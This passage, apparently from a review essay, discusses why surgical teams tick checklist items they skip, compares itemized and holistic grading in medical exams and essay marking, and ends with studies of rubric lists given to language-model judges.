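Teams often skip the Sign Out because it comes at an awkward time. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) reports on 72 Time Outs at a hospital in Basel, where teams confirmed nearly every item at least 96% of the time. But they carried out only 7 of 32 Sign Outs correctly. In the other 25, the surgeon or nurses had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. If the team waits until the wound is closed, the surgeon may be gone, and if they start earlier, the nurses may still be counting the instruments. Teams at the five British hospitals attempted a Sign Out in only 26 of 294 operations. In *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*, Vogts, Hannam and colleagues observed 100 operations in New Zealand, where teams did the Sign In 99% of the time and the Sign Out 2% of the time. Since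 the rates were low in all three countries, the timing of the Sign Out is probably more to blame than careless staff.

Another cause is confusion about who should lead the checklist. ECRI (2014), a US patient-safety organization, describes a children's hospital that expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. The hospital adapted the checklist with its staff, clarified what it expected and standardized the process. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years.

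The pattern varies from place to place. Batool, Naeem and Rehman (2025), in *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance by Conducting an Audit*, found introductions in about 93% of 200 operations at a hospital in Lahore, but a record of known allergies in only 64%. They combined direct observation with completed forms, so some of the introductions may have been ticked without taking place.

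### Whether patients do better when teams finish the checklist

If the checks prevent harm, patients should do better when teams complete more of them. In *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012), van Klei, Hoff and colleagues studied 25,513 adults in the Netherlands to find out whether the checklist's benefits came from completing it or from a general increase in awareness of safety. The odds ratio for death, relative to patients treated before the checklist was introduced, was 0.44 when teams completed the checklist (interval 0.28 to 0.70), 1.09 when they completed part of it (0.78 to 1.52) and 1.16 when they completed none of it (0.86 to 1.56). The odds of death were therefore less than half as high with a complete checklist, while an incomplete one brought no visible benefit. Teams completed the checklist in only 39% of operations.

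Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, found a similar pattern for complications but not for deaths. They followed 6,714 patients at five English hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Teams completed all three parts of the checklist in 62% of operations. The risk of a complication was 11.2% with a complete checklist and 16.9% otherwise. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio for a complication with a complete checklist was 0.57. They estimated that completing every checklist could prevent 14% of complications.

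That estimate is right only if the checklist caused the whole difference, and there is good reason to doubt that it did. A checklist is easier to finish when the patient is stable and nobody is in a hurry. In the Swiss records that Fridrich and colleagues collected, emergencies made up 18% of operations in which teams used all three parts of the checklist, and 45% of those in which they used none. Biffl and colleagues note that teams in the Dutch study also complied poorly in urgent cases and with sicker patients.

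An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 routine operations, in which 1% of patients die, and 2,000 emergency operations, in which 6% die. Suppose also that the checklist does nothing to prevent deaths, and that teams complete it in half of the routine operations and a tenth of the emergencies.

| | Routine | Emergency | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
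| Checklist completed | 4,000 | 200 | 52 | 1.2% |
| Checklist not completed | 4,000 | 1,800 | 148 | 2.6% |

A useless checklist appears to halve deaths. The hospital's overall death rate stays at 2%, so the completed group looks better than before the checklist and the other group looks worse. The Dutch odds ratios roughly fit this pattern, although the two above 1 could be due to chance. However, sorting patients this way can't lower the overall death rate, and deaths in the Dutch study did fall after the checklist came in, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The checklist may therefore have helped, but probably by much less than the odds ratio of 0.44 suggests.

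Statistical adjustment can remove the effect of differences that hospitals record, such as age or urgency, but patient files rarely record how well a team worked together. Sens, Viprey and colleagues, in *Safety Attitude of Operating Room Personnel Associated With Accurate Completion*, start from the idea that the way a team carries out the checklist may reflect its teamwork and attitude to safety. A careful team may both finish its checklists and notice internal bleeding sooner. The patient's condition can also affect whether the checklist is completed, since a team whose patient is dying during surgery is unlikely to stop for a Sign Out.

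Both studies also grouped operations by how much of the checklist teams completed, which is a poor measure of how well they did each check. There is much less evidence that fidelity itself predicts outcomes. In the Copenhagen recordings, eight patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Their teams had done an average of 43% of the Sign In items, compared with 40% across all operations, and 45% of the Time Out items, compared with 47%. Eight patients are too few to show whether fidelity and returns to hospital are related. A fairer test would randomly assign some teams to get help carrying out the checklist properly, as the BetterBirth trial did in childbirth.

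### A memory aid or a conversation

How much a silent tick matters depends on how the checklist helps patients. It may work as a memory aid, as when a nurse reads the line about antibiotics, realizes that nobody has given them, and someone gives them before the first cut. This can happen quickly, even when everyone else is paying little attention. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* describes a hospital where most Time Outs took less than a minute and at least one person was distracted in 10% of them, but staff still stopped ten Time Outs because of a safety concern.

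The checklist may also work by getting the team to talk. Haynes and colleagues wrote that the spoken checks were meant to create "a collective awareness" of whether the team was completing its safety steps. A surgeon who warns of heavy bleeding gives the anaesthetist time to order blood. A junior nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to point out a mistake later, even one that no checklist mentions.

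A nurse who works through the checklist silently but looks at each item should still prevent missed antibiotics and lost sponges if the checklist is mainly a memory aid, but should achieve very little if it helps by getting staff to talk, even when every tick is true. Neither explanation predicts any benefit when a nurse ticks boxes without looking, as at the African hospital.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. At one hospital in the 2009 study, complications fell although teams did the measured steps no more often than before, which is easier to explain by better communication than by better memory. But *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* warns that adopting the checklist does not automatically improve teamwork. Different items probably work in different ways. If conversation accounts for much of the benefit, the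 Colorado results are worrying, because the checks that teams most often skipped were largely the ones that required conversation.

### How ticking becomes a ritual

Sociologists described ritual compliance long before the surgical checklist existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal procedures because governments, professions and the public expect them to. The procedure makes a school or hospital look legitimate, whether or not it improves the work. When it gets in the way of daily work, the organization can keep it on paper while staff carry on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid inspecting the work closely and trust that everyone is acting in good faith, so nobody has to plan a deception. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where an organization's survival depends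 on meeting outside expectations and its results are hard to measure.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why outside inspection may not help. Auditors often can't judge the work directly, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it. An auditor can count completed checklists quickly, but would have to watch many operations to learn whether anyone was listening. Power called such audits rituals of verification because they can reassure people without revealing much about the work. The audits at the two British hospitals fit this description, since they generally didn't show how teams used the checklist. Fridrich and colleagues likewise warn that high compliance rates can create a false sense of safety.

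In *Reality check for checklists* (2009), Charles Bosk, Mary Dixon-Woods and two colleagues discussed a programme that had sharply reduced catheter infections in Michigan's intensive care units. They argued that the simple checklist, which many people credited for the reduction, was only one part of the programme. The units also received figures on their own infection rates, and nurses had support when they challenged doctors who skipped a step. A hospital that copies only the checklist lacks these other measures, which make people follow it.

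Together, these arguments predict ritual compliance where an outside authority requires a procedure, publishes or rewards ticked checklists, and doesn't look at the work. Ontario met all these conditions, but that doesn't prove its teams were only ticking boxes.

The African hospital doesn't fit the prediction well. Nobody there monitored the checklist, and a nurse said that nothing happened to people who left it blank, yet nurses still ticked boxes for checks nobody had done. The researchers linked the misleading records to fear, since staff did not trust their managers or the legal system to treat them fairly, and an honest record of a missed step could put them at risk. The British hospitals audited checklist use and could discipline staff who refused to take part, but their teams did the checks more faithfully. Pressure to comply can therefore help, although in Britain it was more effective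 at getting teams to use the checklist than at getting everyone to stop and listen.

It may help more to have someone in the room who can tell whether the check has happened. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* reports 484 observations of the checks before children's non-emergency operations. Of six checks that parents could help with, such as the child's weight and allergies, staff typically did five aloud when a parent was present and two when no parent was. Parents know the answers and can hear whether anyone has asked the questions, but they may also have been absent more often when staff were rushed, which would explain some of the difference.

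## Overall and itemized grading of people's work

Most of the trouble with surgical checklists came from false ticks, but the chest-pain example showed that a score can mislead even when every tick is right. The alternative is holistic scoring, in which the grader makes one overall judgement. Psychologists who study prediction have mostly favoured adding up separate scores, while people who examine doctors and mark essays have often defended overall judgement.

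### Why formulas often beat experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared two ways of using the same facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion, while the mechanical method applies a fixed procedure such as an equation. Adding up the ticks on a checklist is mechanical, even if each tick takes judgement.

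Later evidence supported Meehl's conclusion in favour of formulas. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas' predictions were about 10% more accurate than experts' on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They often only matched the experts, but they are inexpensive to use and always give the same answer for the same data.

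The psychologist Robyn Dawes explained this pattern in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). People are good at noticing the facts that matter but bad at combining them. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated particular features of each sample, then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the feature ratings predicted survival when a researcher combined them in an equation.

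Part of the problem is that people are inconsistent. In another study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each of them, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers then worked out how much weight each judge tended to give each fact, and put those weights into a formula. The formulas did better than the judges, with an average correlation of 0.50, because they applied each judge's weights in the same way to everyone.

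### Equal weights

The choice of weights mattered little. When researchers gave all ten facts the same weight, the correlation was 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.57 they got by estimating the best weights from some of the students and testing them on the rest. At the University of Oregon, an equal-weight formula with three facts had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that staff later gave graduate students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

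An invented example shows why equal weights work so well. Suppose a university knows each applicant's test score, grades and references, and the best possible weights for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each number below is the distance from the average applicant, in standard deviations.

| Applicant | Test | Grades | References | Best weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
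| Ben | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Cara | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Dan | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.90 | −0.83 |

Both formulas rank Ana first and Dan last. They differ only in how they order Ben and Cara, who are fairly close under both. An admissions officer who was struck by Ben's test score but judged Ana mainly on her references would put Ben ahead of Ana, which is a mistake under either formula.

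Equal weights can beat estimated ones when there is too little data to estimate the weights well. Dawes says good estimates need 15 to 20 cases for each variable in the formula. With fewer, the estimated weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

Dawes thought the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". This works only if experts choose relevant facts and the facts are on comparable scales, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades almost irrelevant. Most importantly, someone must know whether a higher value of each fact predicts a better or worse outcome, and the direction must stay the same whatever the other facts are. If higher test scores predicted success for some applicants and failure for others, no fixed positive weight would be right.

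Adding up scores also depends on nobody gaming the formula, a condition Dawes does not discuss. The Hodgkin's patients could not improve their biopsies to get a better score. But if applicants learned that references counted for a third of the total, they would look for more flattering referees, and references would become a worse guide to ability. The evidence for adding up scores is therefore stronger support for using a rubric to measure answers than for training a model to score well on that rubric.

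### Experienced doctors in clinical examinations

Medical schools test practical skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through timed stations, where they might question an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure on a model. Examiners score them with a checklist, an overall rating (which medical educators call a global rating), or both.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, reported the best-known evidence against checklists. They had 14 medical students, 14 doctors training in family medicine and 14 experienced family doctors interview actors playing psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors received the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

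Suppose a patient comes in with a red, swollen and painful big toe, and the checklist has 12 questions worth one point each. An experienced doctor suspects gout at once, asks whether it has happened before and which medicines the patient takes, checks for fever, and stops, scoring 3. A student who has no idea what is wrong asks about diet, family history, recent travel and the rest of a memorized list, and scores 11. The student scores higher because the checklist rewards each question asked and gives the doctor no credit for knowing which ones to skip.

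Dawes's conditions help to explain the problem. Students ask more of the right questions as they become competent junior doctors, but experienced doctors may ask fewer as their skill grows, because they need fewer to reach the diagnosis. The same tick can then indicate more skill in one candidate and less in another, so adding up ticks no longer works.

But low checklist scores can also be deserved. An infected joint can look like gout, so a doctor who skipped the question about fever might miss something dangerous. In Hodges and colleagues' experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. The groups were small, so the experienced doctors may still have been better at diagnosis, but the examiners giving overall ratings may also have been partly rewarding a confident manner.

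Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*. They filmed 23 medical staff and students putting a breathing tube into a model of a newborn baby, and experts scored the films. Those who had never done it successfully on a real baby averaged 6.3 out of 18. The average rose to 13.8 among people with 30 to 100 successes, then dropped to 10.5 among those with more than 100. The most experienced may have left out steps they considered unnecessary or picked up bad habits. With so few people in each group, a couple of poor performances could also have produced much of the drop.

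Other examinations have not shown the problem. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested doctors' ability to scan a heart with ultrasound and found median checklist scores of 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. In another examination, doctors in their first four years of internal medicine training were scored both ways, and only 1 of the 27 stations had overall ratings that rose with seniority and checklist scores that did not. However, that examination included no doctors with decades of practice, who are the most likely to take shortcuts.

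The broadest evidence comes from *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015), which covers 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, in which examiners used both checklists and overall ratings. Checklists did better than their critics had suggested. Examiners scoring the same performance agreed about equally well with either method (average reliability was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings). The two methods also usually distinguished junior from senior trainees about equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the overall rating.

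Overall ratings were also more consistent than checklist scores from one station to the next (0.80 against 0.69). This may be because the ratings captured a general skill, or because most examinations used the same rating scale at every station but a different checklist for each.

In 39 of the 45 studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, the same examiner filled in both forms, so each score may have influenced the other. An earlier experiment avoided this by scoring 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others with only one overall rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable and agreed about equally well with a written test. Nearly all the studies in the review tested technical procedures, such as stitching or inserting a tube, in which the right steps are fairly well known. The review's results may not apply to conversations with patients, where Hodges and colleagues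 found the problem.

A checklist may leave an examiner little discretion, but its writers still use subjective judgement when they choose and weight the items. Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, notes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count.

### What a list of criteria leaves out of an essay

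Essays are harder to itemize than medical procedures because two excellent essays may have little in common. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that a list of criteria written in advance can't fully capture the quality of such work. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Any list short enough to use therefore leaves out most of what might make an essay good or bad.

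Making the list longer doesn't solve this. Criteria such as "coherence" and "structure" overlap, so a marker may count one strength twice. Some qualities are hard to put into words. Criteria also interact, and even six of them make 15 pairs. A confident tone, for example, improves an essay with strong evidence but makes one with weak evidence worse. A marker who scores tone and evidence separately and adds the results will miss this interaction.

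Sadler proposes a strict test for whether a list of criteria is good enough. Nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The museum curator's rubric fails the second part because none of its criteria covers obscurity.

Some work can be graded by itemized criteria alone. Sadler gives the example of students devising a method for solving a class of technical problems, which a marker can judge by whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, those criteria define quality for that task.

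Sadler describes markers who decide on an overall grade first and then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. To the student, the grade looks as if it was calculated from the scores. Sadler learned of this from conversations with academics rather than a count, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

Sadler also rejects using research on formulas to justify itemized grading. The formulas that Meehl and Dawes discuss predict something that researchers can check later, such as a student's grades or a patient's survival. No later event reveals an essay's true grade, so nobody can test whether the criteria and weights are right. Dawes took nearly the opposite view, that even when no outcome can be measured, a simple formula is worth using if people know which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower the score.

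Overall grades can't be checked against an outcome either. Sadler acknowledges that overall judgement has well-documented faults. Markers get tired, become more lenient or severe as they go, and mark an average essay down if they have just read several good ones. They may also favour students they like. Sadler's argument is a good reason to expect itemized and overall grades to differ, but it is weaker evidence that the overall grade is the right one.

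### When students know the criteria

Criteria can also change how students work if they see them before they start. *Assessment as learning* (Torrance, 2007) reports on research in British schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education. Clear criteria made it easier for teachers to coach students, give them practice and comment on their work, which helped to raise achievement. But this also encouraged students to treat the course as a set of requirements to get through, and Torrance concluded that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning.

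This differs from ritual compliance in surgery because the students' work did meet the criteria, but it is hard to know what else they gained. If a student's coursework improves after a teacher explains that it must "evaluate two alternative theories", the student may have learned to weigh up theories, or only to include a paragraph that begins with "alternatively". Either would raise the mark, so someone would have to test the student on a different task, without the same list, to tell which had happened.

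Teachers still have good reason to share their criteria. In the research collection *Transparency in Assessment*, Jönsson and Prins point to evidence that explicit criteria can improve students' performance, reduce their anxiety and help them monitor their own work. Keeping the criteria secret would also favour students who already know what teachers want, perhaps because their parents went to university.

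### Agreement is not accuracy

Much of the dispute comes from confusing reliability with validity. Reliability is how consistently a method scores the same work, for example when two people grade it. Validity is how well the score measures what it is supposed to measure. If teachers graded essays by counting the words, their grades would be perfectly reliable but almost worthless as a measure of the essays' quality.

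Itemized grading often improves agreement between graders. In *Analytic or holistic?*, Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) had teachers of English and mathematics grade the same students' work. Some graded each assignment separately before settling on a final grade, and others judged all the work together. The teachers who graded each assignment separately agreed more, clearly in English and less clearly in mathematics. But the teachers who judged the work as a whole referred to criteria more often when they explained their grades. The experiment split the work into assignments, not criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about rubrics.

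Agreement rises partly because a narrow requirement leaves less room for interpretation. In Johnston and colleagues' study, examiners agreed more when they scored each step as done correctly or not than when they could also give a middle score for partial success. The two-level scores also matched the examiners' overall ratings slightly better, so the simplification seems to have done no harm. Validity suffers when the list's author replaces a requirement that matters, such as "the evidence supports the argument", with one that is easier to check, such as "cites at least three sources".

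Adding up item scores can also make markers seem to agree more than they do. If one marker gives an essay 2 for argument and 4 for style, and another gives it 4 and 2, both report a total of 6. Sadler points out that many combinations of scores produce a middling total, so markers who agree on the total can still disagree about the work.

A standard formula from test theory shows how reliability and validity interact:

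$$r = \rho\sqrt{R}$$

Here $R$ is the reliability of one grader's score, $\rho$ is the correlation the score would have with true quality if graders had no random disagreement, and $r$ is the correlation a single grader's score actually has with quality. In the heart ultrasound study, reliability between examiners was 0.95 for the total checklist score and 0.61 for the overall rating, although it was only 0.66 for the average checklist score. Suppose another examination had reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.61, but its checklist missed a lot of what matters, so that $\rho$ was 0.6 for the checklist and 0.9 for the overall rating. One examiner's checklist score would then have a correlation of 0.58 with quality, compared with 0.70 for the overall rating, so the rating would be the better measure even though examiners disagree about it far more.

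Averaging three examiners' scores would raise these figures to 0.59 and 0.82. Averaging removes much of the random disagreement that weakened the overall rating, but it can't restore what the checklist left out. It also doesn't remove biases the examiners share. If the same confident manner charms all three, they will agree on the wrong score.

A better checklist would reverse the result. If both methods had a $\rho$ of 0.9, the checklist would reach 0.88 with one examiner and the overall rating would stay at 0.70. High agreement is therefore useful, but it is not evidence that the checklist contains the right items.

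### Ticking first and judging last

An obvious compromise is for the examiner to complete the checklist and then give an overall rating. The checklist draws attention to details the examiner might forget, and the rating allows for anything the list doesn't cover.

Regehr and three colleagues (1998) tested this with 53 trainee surgeons, who each performed eight simulated procedures. Two qualified surgeons marked each procedure. One filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, and the other gave only an overall rating. The researchers used years of training as a rough measure of the trainees' skill and checked how well each score predicted it.

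Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in training. Adding the same examiner's overall rating raised this to 71%, so the examiners had noticed something their checklists did not record. But examiners who completed a checklist first did not give significantly better ratings than those who used none. Consistency between stations was 0.89 with a checklist and 0.85 without. The results were similar when the researchers compared the scores with independent evaluations of the finished operations.

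Filling in the checklist first did not improve these examiners' later judgement or noticeably harm it. They were qualified surgeons, who probably knew what to look for without a list. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists most help examiners who are less familiar with the task. Experiments with language-model judges have tested the same question on essays and other work. Even when the examiner is an expert, a completed checklist can show a trainee which steps went wrong, which a single overall rating can't do.

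The compromise also brings back the inconsistency that formulas remove, because the examiner can overrule the total for some candidates and not for others. Dawes reported that a hospital had stopped using a formula to diagnose mental illness because the formula made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better. Dawes knew of few universities that used a formula for admissions, and those used it only to screen applicants and left the final choice to people. Dawes thought exceptions needed great care, because a committee that admits someone with a low score for a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

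## When a list of criteria makes an AI judge more accurate

Filling in a checklist first was of little help to the qualified surgeons who rated trainees in Regehr's experiment, but a language-model judge may need more help. In *Prosa*, a test of chatbots on Brazilian users' conversations, Malaquias (2026) argues that an overall score requires the judge to combine many aspects of an answer into one number, which only a strong model does reliably. A list of yes-or-no questions splits the job into smaller ones. Researchers test this approach by having judges evaluate finished answers with and without a list, then checking which verdicts agree better with people's choices or with a known correct answer. Lists greatly improved accuracy in some of these experiments and reduced it in others.

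### A clear gain on medical answers

Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of several sizes on pairs of medical answers, using about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. Practitioners had approved one answer in each pair, and the researchers had made the other by introducing faults. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and got the pair right if the approved answer scored higher. Every judge got more pairs right when it was given criteria written for that prompt. The smallest judges improved most, which brought their accuracy closer to that of the large ones.

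The judge read the whole list and then gave a single rating, so this experiment shows that criteria can guide an overall judgement, but not that adding up ticks works better than judging without a list.

The lists that helped most came from a model that had seen a reference answer. Lists written without one helped less but were still better than no list. Part of the advantage may come from the test's design. A list based on an expert's answer contains the points the expert made, so a judge can easily catch a deliberate edit that removes or garbles one of them, whereas the errors in ordinary answers are unplanned and may be harder to catch.

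### Lists written by experts and by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters who writes the list. It used 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had picked the better answer. Seven language models judged the pairs with no list, with a list they had written themselves, and with a list from human experts. The experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, without seeing the answers.

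Gemini-3-Pro chose the better answer 57.3% of the time with no list, 60.4% with its own list and 82.5% with the experts' list. Across the seven judges, using their own lists raised accuracy by 2 to 19 percentage points, and switching to the experts' lists raised it by another 22 to 28. The gap between the two kinds of list was 28 points for GPT-5.1 and 27 for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so greater ability had not narrowed it. Newer models have since replaced these judges and may write better lists.

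Judges do better on everyday answers than these figures suggest. GPT-4o-mini was right only 40.2% of the time without a list, worse than tossing a coin, because Zhang and colleagues had looked for difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gain from a list is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where appearances mislead less often. The experts also took unusual care with their lists. Two people independently wrote a version of each one, and a senior reviewer merged the two.

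Two examples show what the models' lists missed. One user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL query to the format used by the MongoDB database. Covering every case is unrealistic, and the experts' list required the answer to include this limitation. The model's list required particular software libraries instead, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the AI to ask for the rate, but the model's list checked the arithmetic and rewarded an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%.

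In both cases the model took the request literally and listed what a complete answer would contain. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of getting models to write lists, and the resulting lists covered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. Having the model write more lists didn't help much. Gemini-3-Flash was right about 58% of the time with its own full list, but 75% with just two criteria picked at random from the experts' list.

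### When a list is worse than none

A model can also judge less accurately when it uses a list it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues cite a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% as evidence that a bad rubric is worse than no rubric. The figures come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several ways of writing lists on two sets of answer pairs. JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has choices that people made between chatbots' answers.

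| List given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Lists written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by at least 10 points for both judges on both tests, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But model-written lists don't always lower accuracy, since judges were more accurate with the refined lists than with no list in every case.

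GPT-4o's accuracy of 42.9% may be due to tied scores rather than to lists that pointed it towards the wrong answer. Under Shen and colleagues' scoring rule, one answer beats another only if its total is higher. Suppose a list for a mathematics problem requires the answer to show each step, explain the method and state a final result. A correct solution and a wrong one could both meet all three criteria and tie. If ties count as errors, a list that can't separate the answers will score below 50%.

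This may also explain why prompt-only lists helped in the other two experiments. In *RubricBench*, even a crude list could shift the judge's attention from length and formatting to what the user had asked for. Gunjal and colleagues' judges could use the list as a guide and still notice other faults. A JudgeBench question may depend on whether a calculation is right, which a list can't test if its author doesn't know the answer.

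Whoever writes the criteria can use sample answers to see where answers differ. In Shen and colleagues' method, a model reads eight sample answers and drafts criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure then removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a stronger model's.

Some of the improvement probably depended on which models wrote the sample answers that the list's author saw. Half the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4o, and may have contained solutions that GPT-4o would not have found. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy on JudgeBench with the refined lists was 62.3% instead of 73.3%, which was still higher than with no list.

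### Asking all the questions at once

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared overall scores with itemized ones for student essays and for answers to detailed instructions. They measured how well judges agreed with people using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. A judge who is harsher than people but puts the answers in the same order still gets a perfect tau. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal answers, gives the formula for the version that allows for ties:

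$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of answers that the two raters put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_x$ is the number of pairs that only the first rater ties, and $T_y$ is the number that only the second rater ties. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

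Suppose people rank answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and a judge scores them 4, 4, 2 and 3 by counting how many of four requirements each one meets. These scores match the human ranking on four of the six pairs, tie A with B, and wrongly put D above C, so tau is 3/√(5×6), or 0.55. A more lenient judge scores the answers 4, 4, 3 and 4. Its scores match the human ranking on two pairs, get one wrong and tie three, so tau drops to 1/√(3×6), or 0.24.

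For the instruction-following answers, Huynh and colleagues compared the judges with people on both overall scores and yes-or-no answers.

| What the judge did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Answered the questions one at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Answered all the questions in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.536 would mean that the judge and the people agreed on about 77% of pairs, and a tau of 0.167 would mean they agreed on about 58%. Most of the fall came from asking all the questions in one prompt, rather than from itemized judging itself. In that version, the judges strongly favored answering yes, as the lenient judge did in the example.

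Huynh and colleagues suggest that their method of combining the answers may also be a problem, because the share of yeses gives trivial and vital requirements the same weight. That can't explain the gap between 0.464 and 0.167, since both results used the same questions and the same method of combining the answers. But it may help explain why the lists did no better than an overall score. Even for the people, the tau between overall scores and yes-or-no answers was only just over 0.5.

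For essays, the researchers used a stricter rule, called Pareto dominance, to compare separate scores with overall ones. One essay beat another only if it scored at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one. Suppose one essay gets 5 for ideas, 5 for organization and 3 for spelling, and another gets 2, 2 and 4. The first essay wins 13 to 8 if the scores are added, but neither wins under Pareto dominance because the second scored higher on spelling. This rule requires no choice of weights, but it discards many clear preferences and so tends to understate how well the two kinds of score agree.

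### Essays, where qualities overlap

Asking about one quality at a time helped with some of the essays. On the first task, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with people's at a tau of 0.437. Its scores for separate qualities, such as organization and word choice, correlated with people's scores for the same qualities at 0.36 to 0.50, and at 0.47 to 0.55 once the prompt included examples and more context. On another task, the overall scores already reached 0.695, and the separate scores did no better. Huynh and colleagues think splitting the score helped on the first task because its instructions for overall scoring were unusually complicated.

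*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays. It measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when scores match perfectly, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 for overall scores. For separate qualities, it averaged 0.41 on one collection of essays and 0.32 on another.

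The drop may have little to do with splitting the score, because the overall and separate scores came from different collections of essays, with different students and marking scales. Within the last collection, agreement ranged from 0.57 for cohesion to 0.20 for grammar. The model marked grammar about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues note that a small set of essays marked by people would be enough to estimate and correct such a steady bias.

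Comparing short and long prompts is fairer because both were used on the same essays. For scores on individual qualities, giving the model only the names of the qualities and the scale usually worked better than adding a full description of each level. In the collection with the lowest agreement, agreement was 0.32 with the short prompt and 0.24 with the long one. For overall scores, the detailed description raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.60. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions at once give the model too many competing instructions.

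### What the lawyers' rankings measured

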